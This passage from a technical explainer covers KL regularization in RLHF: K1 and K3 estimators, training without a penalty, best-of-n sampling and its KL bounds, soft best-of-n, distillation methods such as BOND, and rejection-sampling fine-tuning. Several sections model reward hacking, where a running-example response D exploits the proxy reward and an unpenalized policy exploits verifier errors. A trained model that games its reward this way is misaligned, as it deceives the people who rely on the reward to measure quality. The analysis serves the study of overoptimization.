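| Penalty that the updates enforce | Probability of D, β = 1 | Mean true reward, β = 1 | Probability of D, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(policy to reference), as intended | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.9996 |
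| D(reference to policy), from K3 in the loss | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| None on average, from K1 in the loss | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the exploit gets twice as much probability under the K3 loss, because D(reference || policy) does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. But this KL direction is mass-covering, so at β = 0.1 it leaves more probability on A, B and C. The same nominal β can therefore restrain the policy more weakly or more strongly.

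*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested both estimates in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Intended gradient; stable | Zero average gradient; often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Opposite KL direction for each token; stable |

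For a one-token response, K3 in the reward lowers D(policy || reference) but raises D(reference || policy). This rewards the policy for no longer producing responses that the reference model gives, which may help explain the collapse. Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

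Tang and Munos found almost no difference between K3 in the loss and a correct gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.001. But they compared training rewards at equal KL distance, while Shah and colleagues compared test accuracy at equal β. Training with two different penalties can follow the same curve of reward against KL distance and still end at different points on it. Tang and Munos did find a large difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. In that experiment, the smaller model started much further from its reference.

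Even a correct gradient for each token's own penalty is incomplete, because an early token also affects which tokens follow, and so affects their penalties. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by penalizing each token for the log-ratios from that point to the end of the response. It adds this penalty after computing GRPO's advantages, because a penalty inside the reward would be normalized too. If all eight answers in a group were correct, for example, their penalized rewards would differ only by the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation would then cancel the KL coefficient β, so a tiny penalty would have the same effect as a huge one.

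This is consistent with the success of K1 in the reward, because Shah and colleagues ran those comparisons with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The best place for the penalty therefore depends on how the algorithm computes advantages.

### Training with β = 0

Developers who train with verifiers often set the coefficient to zero. Lambert's September 2026 edition lists this among common practices for reasoning models and names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. The first three are among the 26 notable reasoning-model reports from 2025 that the book tabulates. The full count among those 26 may be higher, since Lambert adds that others do the same and warns that reports may not mention every technique used.

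Lambert gives two reasons for dropping the penalty: training runs became longer, so a penalty would hold back more exploration, and verifiers are less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The second reason depends on the verifier's accuracy, because nothing in an unpenalized objective discourages the policy from exploiting the verifier's systematic errors.

People most often cite PPO-style clipping as the alternative to the KL penalty. A reply to Korbak's blog post predicted that well-tuned PPO could work without the penalty because its own local restraint would control how fast the policy changes. But clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, when the ratio of new to old policy probabilities is exactly one. Lambert notes that language-model training often takes only one step per batch, in which case clipping never applies. DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, takes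 16 steps per batch, however, and Tulu 3 takes four for its two smaller models but one for its 405-billion-parameter model. Some recipes also raise the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster.

With one step per batch and no penalty, the learning rate and the number of steps set how far the policy can move. A 0/1 reward also limits this movement, because the gradient vanishes once every sample passes. In the running example, suppose a verifier accepts only B and C. Any mixture of the two earns the full reward, regardless of its distance from the reference model, so training stops at the first one it reaches. These distances range from 0.80 to 1.90 nats. A reward model's scores seldom stop training this way, because some response usually scores a little higher than the current ones.

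Dropping the penalty can also make training less stable. Large training systems often update the policy while older copies are still generating samples, so the samples lag behind the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable at β = 0.005.

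## Selecting the best of n samples

Best-of-n has one setting, n, the number of responses to draw, and uses no β or gradient. The selected response follows an exact distribution, which is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective for a different reward from the one used to select it.

### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, meaning the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than y. Suppose first that rewards are continuous, so that two samples never tie. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which has probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

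best-of-n(y) = reference(y) · n · F(y)^(n−1).

With n = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely, because F is at most 1.

In the frame of control as inference, best-of-n gives each response the weight F(y)^(n−1), which equals exp((n − 1) · log F(y)). This is the tilted distribution's weight, exp(reward/β), with

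reward = log F(y) and β = 1/(n − 1).

The normalizing constants agree as well. Quantiles of the reference model's own samples follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the average of F^(n−1) is 1/n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive this equivalence and point out that n sets the strength of the KL penalty. Four samples correspond to β = 0.33, and 100 samples to β = 0.01. Without any training, best-of-n therefore samples from the policy that maximizes

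E_policy[log F] − D(policy || reference)/(n − 1).

### Ranks and reward sizes

The reward log F depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's samples, so any strictly increasing transformation of the proxy reward leaves best-of-n unchanged. The weight exp(reward/β), by contrast, depends on the size of reward differences. If response D in the running example scored 10 instead of 2, its probability under the tilted distribution at β = 1 would rise from 0.18 to 0.998, while its probability under best-of-4 would stay at 0.19.

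This protects against a reward model that gives a few responses absurdly high scores, but it is a drawback when the differences between scores are too small to mean anything. If all the scores were within a thousandth of a point of each other, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would barely differ from the reference model, but best-of-n would move just as far from the reference model as before.

The logarithm also makes best-of-n better at avoiding bad responses than at finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log F by log 2, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this logarithmic shape and the insensitivity to scale make the quantile reward harder to hack than an ordinary one. Neither property helps when the top-ranked response exploits a flaw in the reward, because the probability of selecting that response still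 approaches 1 as n grows.

The two kinds of tilting coincide when the proxy reward is itself a scaled and shifted copy of log F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards this is the only case. The reward must have an upper limit b, and below it

F = exp( (reward − b) / (β(n − 1)) ).

Scores then cluster just below the maximum, and lower scores become exponentially rarer. With d equally likely responses instead of a continuum, the same reward leaves a KL divergence of roughly n/(8(n − 2)d²) between the two distributions, or about 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

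For other rewards the match is only approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n resembles an exponential tilt of the raw reward, with β shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 log n). Going from 10 samples to 1,000 lowers this β only 1.7-fold, but lowers the β for log F 111-fold. Both figures describe the same change in policy, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless the reward it divides is also stated.

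### The KL formula and its error

The KL distance of best-of-n takes two steps to derive. The logarithm of the probability ratio for a response is log n + (n − 1) · log F(y). The winner's quantile u is the largest of n uniform draws, so it has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Therefore

D(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. At large n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The reverse divergence, D(reference || best-of-n), is n − 1 − log n, or 94 nats at n = 100. It is this large because best-of-n almost eliminates the responses that the reference model ranks lowest.

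Many papers, including Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per response, ordered from worst to best, with each interval as wide as the response's probability under the reference model. Sampling from the reference model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random point and returning the response whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost, so a response whose interval runs from a to b wins with probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

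The formula is the KL divergence between the distribution of the rightmost point and that of a single uniform point. All points in an interval give the same response, so a point's position within its interval affects the formula but not the policy. Each interval therefore adds an excess of bⁿ − aⁿ times the KL divergence between the rightmost point's distribution within that interval and the uniform distribution on it. Since KL divergence is never negative, the formula never understates the true distance.

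*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound using the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between them. The proof covers tied rewards and infinitely many possible responses. It also shows that the formula is exact when rewards are continuous and no two responses have the same reward.

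The formula's error can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its KL distance from the model approaches but never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats). The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. More generally, if the best response has reference probability ε, the true distance cannot exceed log(1/ε).

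Beirami and colleagues also bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

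For such prompts they propose an estimator that uses the winner's own reference probability, ε:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

A language model can compute ε for any response it has generated, so the estimate needs no further sampling. The estimate never exceeds the older formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true distance, and the results of tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

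The formula overstates distance, so best-of-n's true curve of reward against KL is at least as good as the one in published plots that rely on the formula.

### Best-of-4 in the running example

A group of responses that share a reward wins with probability Fⁿ minus the nth power of the probability of scoring strictly lower. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, responses within the group keep their reference proportions. In the running example at n = 4, A wins only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. B and C together win with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.75, and D wins with the remaining probability, 0.19.

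The table compares this policy with a tilted distribution at the same KL distance, which requires β = 0.64.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

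The formula would give 0.64 nats instead of 0.50 because it assumes that samples never tie, and four samples from three reward levels always include a tie. Beirami and colleagues' estimator averages 0.61 because it accounts for repeated draws of one response but not for ties between different responses, such as B and C.

The tilted distribution has the higher proxy reward, as it must, but best-of-4 has more than twice the true reward. Best-of-4 gains mainly by removing A, while the tilted distribution gives more probability to D, which has the higher score. The invented numbers favor best-of-n because D, the response with the extra point, happens to be the exploit. If D had been truly excellent, the tilted distribution would have had the higher true reward.

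### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

For a given KL distance, no policy has a higher mean reward than the tilted distribution. In the example above, best-of-4 achieves 92% of the tilted distribution's gain in proxy reward over the reference model. The result is similar when rewards are normally distributed, in which case one can calculate both gains for any n. The table gives these gains in standard deviations of the reward under the reference model.

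| n | KL distance | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The last column is √(2 · KL). Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more reward than this, whatever method produced it, if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The reference model's reward distribution therefore prevents any algorithm from beating the square-root growth of reward that Bai and colleagues reported in RLHF runs, but the bound does not explain why training runs come close to it. The bound applies to the reward used for selection, and Mroueh shows that a proxy's overestimates reduce the gain in true reward.

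Best-of-n does even better by win rate, the probability that its response outscores a single sample from the reference model, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The reference model's single sample has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1 samples. For n = 4 with continuous rewards, the win rate is 80%, and the best possible policy at the same KL distance reaches 80.4%.

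Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with sampling until a response exceeds a fixed threshold. At the same KL divergence as best-of-four, 0.64 nats, the threshold method wins 73.5% of the time and needs 1.9 samples on average instead of four. To match best-of-four's 80% win rate, it needs 2.5 samples on average and a divergence of 0.92 nats, so it uses less computation than best-of-n but moves further from the original model for the same win rate.

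Best-of-n falls well short of the tilted distribution when the sizes of reward differences matter most. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The third response is far better than the second, but best-of-n uses only their ranking. At n = 4, it achieves about two thirds of the tilted distribution's gain at the same distance. The shortfall remains visible until n is about 50, when best-of-n selects the third response nearly every time.

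### When the two become equivalent

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) proves that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent for very long responses. The proof assumes that the model draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and that n = exp(mδ), where δ is the permitted KL distance per token. As m increases, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution that solves the KL-constrained problem, divided by m, goes to zero.

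A long response's reward depends only on how often each token occurs in it, so the best of n samples has an unusually favorable mix of tokens. When a response reaches such a high reward by chance, its mix is by far most likely to be the one that the tilted distribution would produce.

Yang and colleagues use a lemma that applies to any model to turn a gap in reward into a bound on divergence. If a policy stays within a KL budget and its mean reward is within ε of the tilted distribution's at that budget, its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. In the running example, best-of-4's mean proxy reward is 0.048 below the tilted distribution's, and dividing by β = 0.64 gives a divergence of 0.08 nats.

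The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. At δ = 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response would need about 22,000 samples. The theorem also limits only the divergence per token, so the total for a whole response could still grow with length, though less than proportionally. The numerical tests are more encouraging, since with random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. But random rewards seldom have a structure like the three-response example.

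Mroueh's bound for finite n does not show that the distributions are close. For rewards between −M and M, the bound contains the factors exp(2M/β) and 1/√n. A tilted distribution can reach a KL distance of log n only if 2M/β is at least log n, which makes the first factor at least n. The bound therefore grows with n.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the assumption that tokens are independent. In their model, each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent contexts. The divergence per token still goes to zero. The theorem covers token-by-token penalties for repetition but not a verifier that checks a final answer, because the verifier's reward is not a sum of local terms. It therefore excludes the rewards that developers most often use to train reasoning models.

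### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n makes the size of reward differences count again. It draws n responses as before, but instead of always returning the highest-scoring one, it picks response i with probability

exp(reward_i/β) / Σ_j exp(reward_j/β),

where the sum runs over the n samples. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows very large, the choice becomes uniform and the result is a plain sample from the reference model. With β fixed and n increasing, the output approaches the tilted distribution, so a developer can sample from the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF without training anything.

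*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how fast this happens:

D(tilted || soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(reward/β) under the reference model divided by its mean. The divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general. In the running example at β = 1 and n = 4, the probabilities are 0.31, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.11, compared with 0.24, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.18 for the tilted distribution. The divergence is 0.02 nats, well under the bound of 0.12. D is the response furthest below its target because four samples often include no D at all.

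The approximation needs more samples when β is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats takes 28 samples at β = 1 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that the softer choice also reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

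### Training the selection into a model

Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for every answer by n. Distillation moves that extra compute to training, by fitting a model whose single samples follow the best-of-n distribution. The target distribution is known exactly, so the developer mainly chooses which direction of the KL divergence to minimize.

To fit a policy to the best-of-n distribution with forward KL, we draw n responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the one with the highest reward. Because best-of-n is a tilted version of the reference distribution, fitting with reverse KL is equivalent to a KL-regularized policy gradient with reward log F and β = 1/(n − 1), where F is the quantile of a response's reward under the reference model. This method samples responses from the policy and uses extra draws from the reference model to estimate their quantiles.

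*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses the reverse direction and optimizes it with PPO. The method estimates F for each prompt before training. Estimates from 250 reference samples per prompt did not differ significantly from estimates based on 600. Once F is estimated, n is only a number in the objective, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no additional sampling. In the forward direction, every increase in n requires more sampling for each training example.

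Amini and colleagues tested variational best-of-n by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. They pooled the trained models from four methods and selected those that no other model beat on both average reward and KL distance. Of these, 50% came from variational best-of-n, 33% from ordinary PPO, 10% from direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses), and 7% from BoNBoN. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, combines fine-tuning on winners with a loss that contrasts the best and worst of n responses. Fine-tuning on winners alone gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL distance.

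On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, variational best-of-n beat PPO at low sampling temperatures, which concentrate output on the most likely tokens, and roughly matched it at high temperatures. Actual best-of-n sampling beat every trained model in both experiments, so distillation recovered only part of its benefit.

Sessa and colleagues use the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of forward and reverse KL. They trained a T5 summarization model to match the best-of-8 distribution and measured both KL divergences from it. Weighting the two equally reduced both. It also raised reward quantiles about as much as reverse KL alone, and more than forward KL alone.

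The practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy. The better anchor response becomes a fine-tuning example. The policy's response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals log F at the median. Because the anchor moves, the algorithm distills best-of-2 repeatedly, and the policy drifts steadily away from the original reference model.

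On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward at a given KL distance than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the best-of-n target, because J-BOND also differs from the REINFORCE runs in its moving anchor and its mix of forward and backward KL. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models.

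Both papers simplify the exact target in ways that are accurate only when ties are rare. Sessa and colleagues omit the correction for ties from the reward because they found that it made little difference. Amini and colleagues also test a simpler lower bound on their objective, in which F counts only strictly worse responses, and find that it performs about as well. In the running example, where ties are common, the first simplification would give D a probability of 0.10 and the second 0.43, compared with 0.19 under true best-of-4. Ties are more common among short answers from a small set of possibilities than among long summaries, so on such short-answer tasks a distilled model could miss the true best-of-n distribution even if it fit the simplified objective perfectly.

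## Fine-tuning on accepted samples

Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners is one of a family of methods that sample responses, discard some, and train on the rest by maximum likelihood. When a verifier is available, the obvious rule is to keep every correct response. The target distribution is then much simpler than the best-of-n distribution, but the objective still depends on how the method combines samples from different prompts and how long it trains on them.

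### Strict rejection sampling and the looser use of the name

In statistics, rejection sampling is an exact way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. Draw a response y from the reference model and accept it with probability

target(y) / (M · reference(y)),

where M is the largest value of target/reference over all responses. Accepted samples follow the target exactly, and on average one draw in M survives. For the tilted distribution at β = 1 in the running example, M is 3.53, and each response's chance of surviving is its success probability from control as inference. Strict rejection sampling therefore really does draw the success variable that other methods use only as a device.

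Computing M requires knowing the highest reward any response could receive, which nobody knows when the reward comes from a neural network. Language-model developers therefore usually use "rejection sampling" more loosely, to mean keeping the correct responses or the top-ranked ones. Keeping the correct responses is still rejection sampling in the strict sense, with an acceptance probability of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, but keeping the best of K is not, because whether a response is kept depends on the other samples in its group.

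Four well-known methods differ in how they generate samples and which ones they keep. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) attempts each question once and keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. It then retries the failed questions with the correct answer as a hint. RFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning, in a narrower sense) samples many solutions per question and keeps the distinct correct ones. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps the response to each prompt that a reward model ranks highest. Meta did the same for Llama 2-Chat, but sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its top-ranked responses.

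| Recipe | Source of samples | What survives | Target for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Previous round's model, one attempt | Correct answers, with or without a hint | Mixture of the filtered model and hinted answers |
| RFT | Supervised model, many attempts | Distinct correct solutions | Closer to equal weight on each solution found |
| RAFT | Current model, K attempts | Highest reward | Best-of-K |
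| Llama 2-Chat | Latest 70B model, K attempts | Highest reward | Best-of-K of the 70B model |

Removing duplicates changes the target. If the running example's filter accepts B, C and D, and there are enough samples to include all three, deduplication gives each a probability of one third. Without deduplication, D would have a probability of only 0.10.

Best-of-K rules and correctness filters also treat hard prompts differently. A best-of-K rule always produces a training example, even when every sample is bad. In the running example with K = 4, the model trains on the useless response A for 6% of groups. A correctness filter produces no training example for a prompt if none of its samples are correct.

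*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of methods such as STaR and ReST-EM to the absence of negative examples. The log-probability of a good response can't rise above zero, so the objective has an upper limit, but the log-probability of a bad response can be pushed down indefinitely.

### The filtered distribution and its distance

Suppose a filter accepts or rejects each response with certainty, and let a be the acceptance rate under the reference model. The target is the reference model conditioned on acceptance:

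filtered(y) = reference(y)/a if the filter accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

Every accepted response becomes 1/a times as likely, so the log-ratio of filtered to reference probability is −log a for all of them. The KL distance is the average of that constant:

D(filtered || reference) = −log a.

A filter that accepts half the samples moves the target 0.69 nats, and one that accepts 1% moves it 4.61 nats. The formula measures distance from the model that generated the samples, so a small Llama 2 model trained on the 70B model's responses could end up much further from its own starting point.

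No other distribution that always passes the filter is closer to the reference model. For any such policy, splitting the log-ratio into two parts gives

D(policy || reference) = D(policy || filtered) − log a.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore makes the smallest change that guarantees acceptance, and it preserves the relative probabilities of the accepted responses.

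In the running example, the filter "proxy reward at least 1" rejects A and accepts everything else, so a = 0.5. The table compares the resulting distribution with the tilted distribution at the same KL distance.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Filter, proxy at least 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
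| Tilted, β = 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The filter does not count D's extra point, so B, C and D all double in probability. The tilted distribution makes D more than seven times as likely. The filter's advantage here depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2 would leave only D, with a KL distance of 3.00 nats and a true reward of −1.

A model that fits the filtered distribution well must also pass the filter often. If D(filtered || policy) is Δ, the policy's success probability is at least exp(−Δ), so a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees at least 98%. The bound requires the exact divergence on the prompts in question, which can be much larger than a low loss on a small training set would suggest.

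### Noisy success and hand-picked thresholds

If the same response sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as it might with human ratings, responses drawn from the target distribution can still fail. Filtering then weights each response's probability by its chance of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After perfect filtering, their probabilities are 0.495 and 0.505, and the overall success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better action would give 0.505, so filtering closes 1% of the gap.

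Russo proves that this caution is general. Imitating successes exactly solves a trust-region problem, which means maximizing a first-order estimate of improvement while limiting how far the policy moves. The limit uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p || q) = Σ q(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) − 1 )²,

and the data determine its size. For a single choice, the relative gain in success rate equals χ²(filtered || reference). Both also equal the squared coefficient of variation of success across actions, that is, its variance divided by its squared mean. With a deterministic filter, all three are (1 − a)/a, or 1 in the running example, where the success rate doubles. In the two-action example they are 0.0001.

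The chi-squared limit is especially strict about rare actions. With a fixed budget, it lets an action's probability grow from δ to order √δ, whereas a limit on D(policy || reference) lets it grow to order 1/log(1/δ). If δ is one in a million, these are about 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constants. Exact filtering can therefore fail by barely changing the policy, but it can't lower the success rate that it filters on. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating exact filtering converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy can take. In the two-action example, getting the better action to 99% would take about 230 rounds.

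The guarantee concerns success as the filter defines it. Continuous rewards require choosing a definition, and Russo distinguishes two. The faithful rule scales the true reward to lie between 0 and 1 and accepts each response with that probability, so the acceptance rate equals the mean scaled reward. The other rule uses a threshold as a proxy. The ratio of its improvement in true reward to the faithful rule's is the product of two factors: how much more sharply its acceptance varies across responses (the ratio of coefficients of variation), and how well its acceptance correlates with the true reward.

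Both factors matter in the running example, where (true reward + 1)/2 serves as the faithful acceptance probability.

| Acceptance rule | Relative sharpness | Correlation with true reward | Mean true reward after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Proxy reward at least 1 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Proxy reward at least 2 | 10.5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |

The middle rule performs better than the faithful one because it separates responses more sharply, and this gain outweighs the loss from occasionally accepting D. With the stricter threshold, the correlation becomes negative, so the sharp separation makes the result worse.

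A high threshold can also hurt performance even when the reward is accurate. Russo simulates 100 slot-machine arms, 99 of which have a mean payout of 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds select the reliable arm and do better than faithful filtering. Very high thresholds favor the volatile arms, which are more likely to produce an extreme payout, so average performance falls.

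### Why filtering climbs the log of the success rate

The filtered distribution describes where training on one batch would end, if the fit were perfect. The direction of the first step shows which function the method climbs when it keeps drawing new samples. Let p be the current policy's probability of success on one prompt. Then

∇log p = ∇p / p

= (1/p) · Σ over accepted y of policy(y) · ∇log policy(y)

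= E_policy[ ∇log policy(y) | y accepted ].

The last line is the average fine-tuning gradient over accepted samples. A method that samples from the current policy, averages over the successes within each prompt, takes one step and samples again therefore climbs log p. REINFORCE averages over all the samples, with failures counting as zero, so its expected gradient is ∇p and it climbs p itself. GRPO divides the centered reward by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which gives

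∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[ 2 · arcsin(√p) ].

Davis and Recht obtain the three objectives this way. On each prompt, all three gradients point in the direction of ∇p and differ only in the prompt's weight.

| Success rate p | REINFORCE weight | Filtering weight, 1/p | GRPO weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
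| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

These weights multiply ∇p, which is small when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain. If a single logit controls success on a prompt, ∇p is p(1 − p). The gradient on the logit is then p(1 − p) for REINFORCE, 1 − p for filtering and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. At p = 0.01, filtering's gradient is about 100 times as large as REINFORCE's and 10 times as large as GRPO's. At p = 0.99, the gradient is about 0.01 for both filtering and REINFORCE, and 0.10 for GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts contributes to its loss of diversity, but leaves a detailed test to later work.

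The logarithm is exact only with unlimited samples. With M samples per prompt, the usual recipe skips the prompt if none is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)^M. When at least one is correct, the average gradient over the successes has expectation ∇p/p. The expected update is therefore

[ 1 − (1 − p)^M ] / p · ∇p.

Davis and Recht integrate this to find the function that the method climbs:

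log p + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) + Σ (1 − p)^r / r, summed over r > M.

The middle term is a constant, and the last term corrects for finite samples. This correction is negligible on easy prompts and very large on hard ones. At p = 0.01, the weight is 7.7 with 8 samples and 47 with 64, compared with 100 for the true logarithm. The weight cannot exceed M. GRPO's limit is √(M − 1), so with 8 samples its weight on an almost impossible prompt approaches 2.65, while filtering's approaches 8.

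Davis and Recht also describe a procedure that maximizes the exact logarithm of p, the probability of a correct response. It samples until B correct responses appear, then averages over those. This takes B/p samples on average, so collecting four correct answers to a prompt the model gets right 1% of the time would take about 400. They show how to choose sample weights that approximate other functions. For example, replacing the standard deviation in GRPO with the variance approximately optimizes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

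### Pooling samples across prompts

Pooling all accepted samples into one dataset lets easy prompts supply more of the data, and the first gradient step then follows expected reward, as with ReST-EM's loss. Russo gives the exact form of that step:

∇(overall success rate) / (overall success rate),

where the overall rate averages over prompts. Pooling therefore climbs the logarithm of the average success rate, and normalizing within each prompt climbs the average of the logarithms.

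If two prompts have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled dataset contains nine times as many responses to the easy prompt, but many of them change the model little because it already answers that way. In the single-logit model, both prompts contribute equally to the first pooled step, since 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.1 · 0.9. Normalizing within each prompt makes the contributions 0.1 and 0.9, so the hard prompt accounts for 90% of the total.

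An update can also improve one objective while worsening the other. Suppose it raises the hard prompt's success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 but lowers the easy one's from 0.9 to 0.65. The average success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.475, so the pooled objective gets worse. But the average logarithm improves, because the product of the two rates rises from 0.09 to 0.195.

Pooling accepted samples across prompts matters when prompts compete for the model's capacity or for a limited number of training steps. If the model could fit every prompt perfectly, it would learn the same filtered distribution for each prompt with or without pooling. RAFT and the Llama 2-Chat recipe weight prompts equally by keeping one winner per prompt. RFT gives more weight to questions with many distinct solutions. STaR's single attempt per question favors easy questions, but its hints recover some of the hard ones.

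### A lower bound for frozen data

After the first gradient step, the samples no longer come from the current policy, so the derivation of log p stops applying. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) instead justify training on a frozen, filtered dataset on the grounds that it raises a lower bound on the success rate.

Start by writing the new policy's success rate as an average over reference samples:

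p = E_reference[ accepted(y) · policy(y)/reference(y) ],

where accepted(y) is 1 or 0. This assumes that the policy produces only responses that the reference model can also produce. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the probability ratio gives
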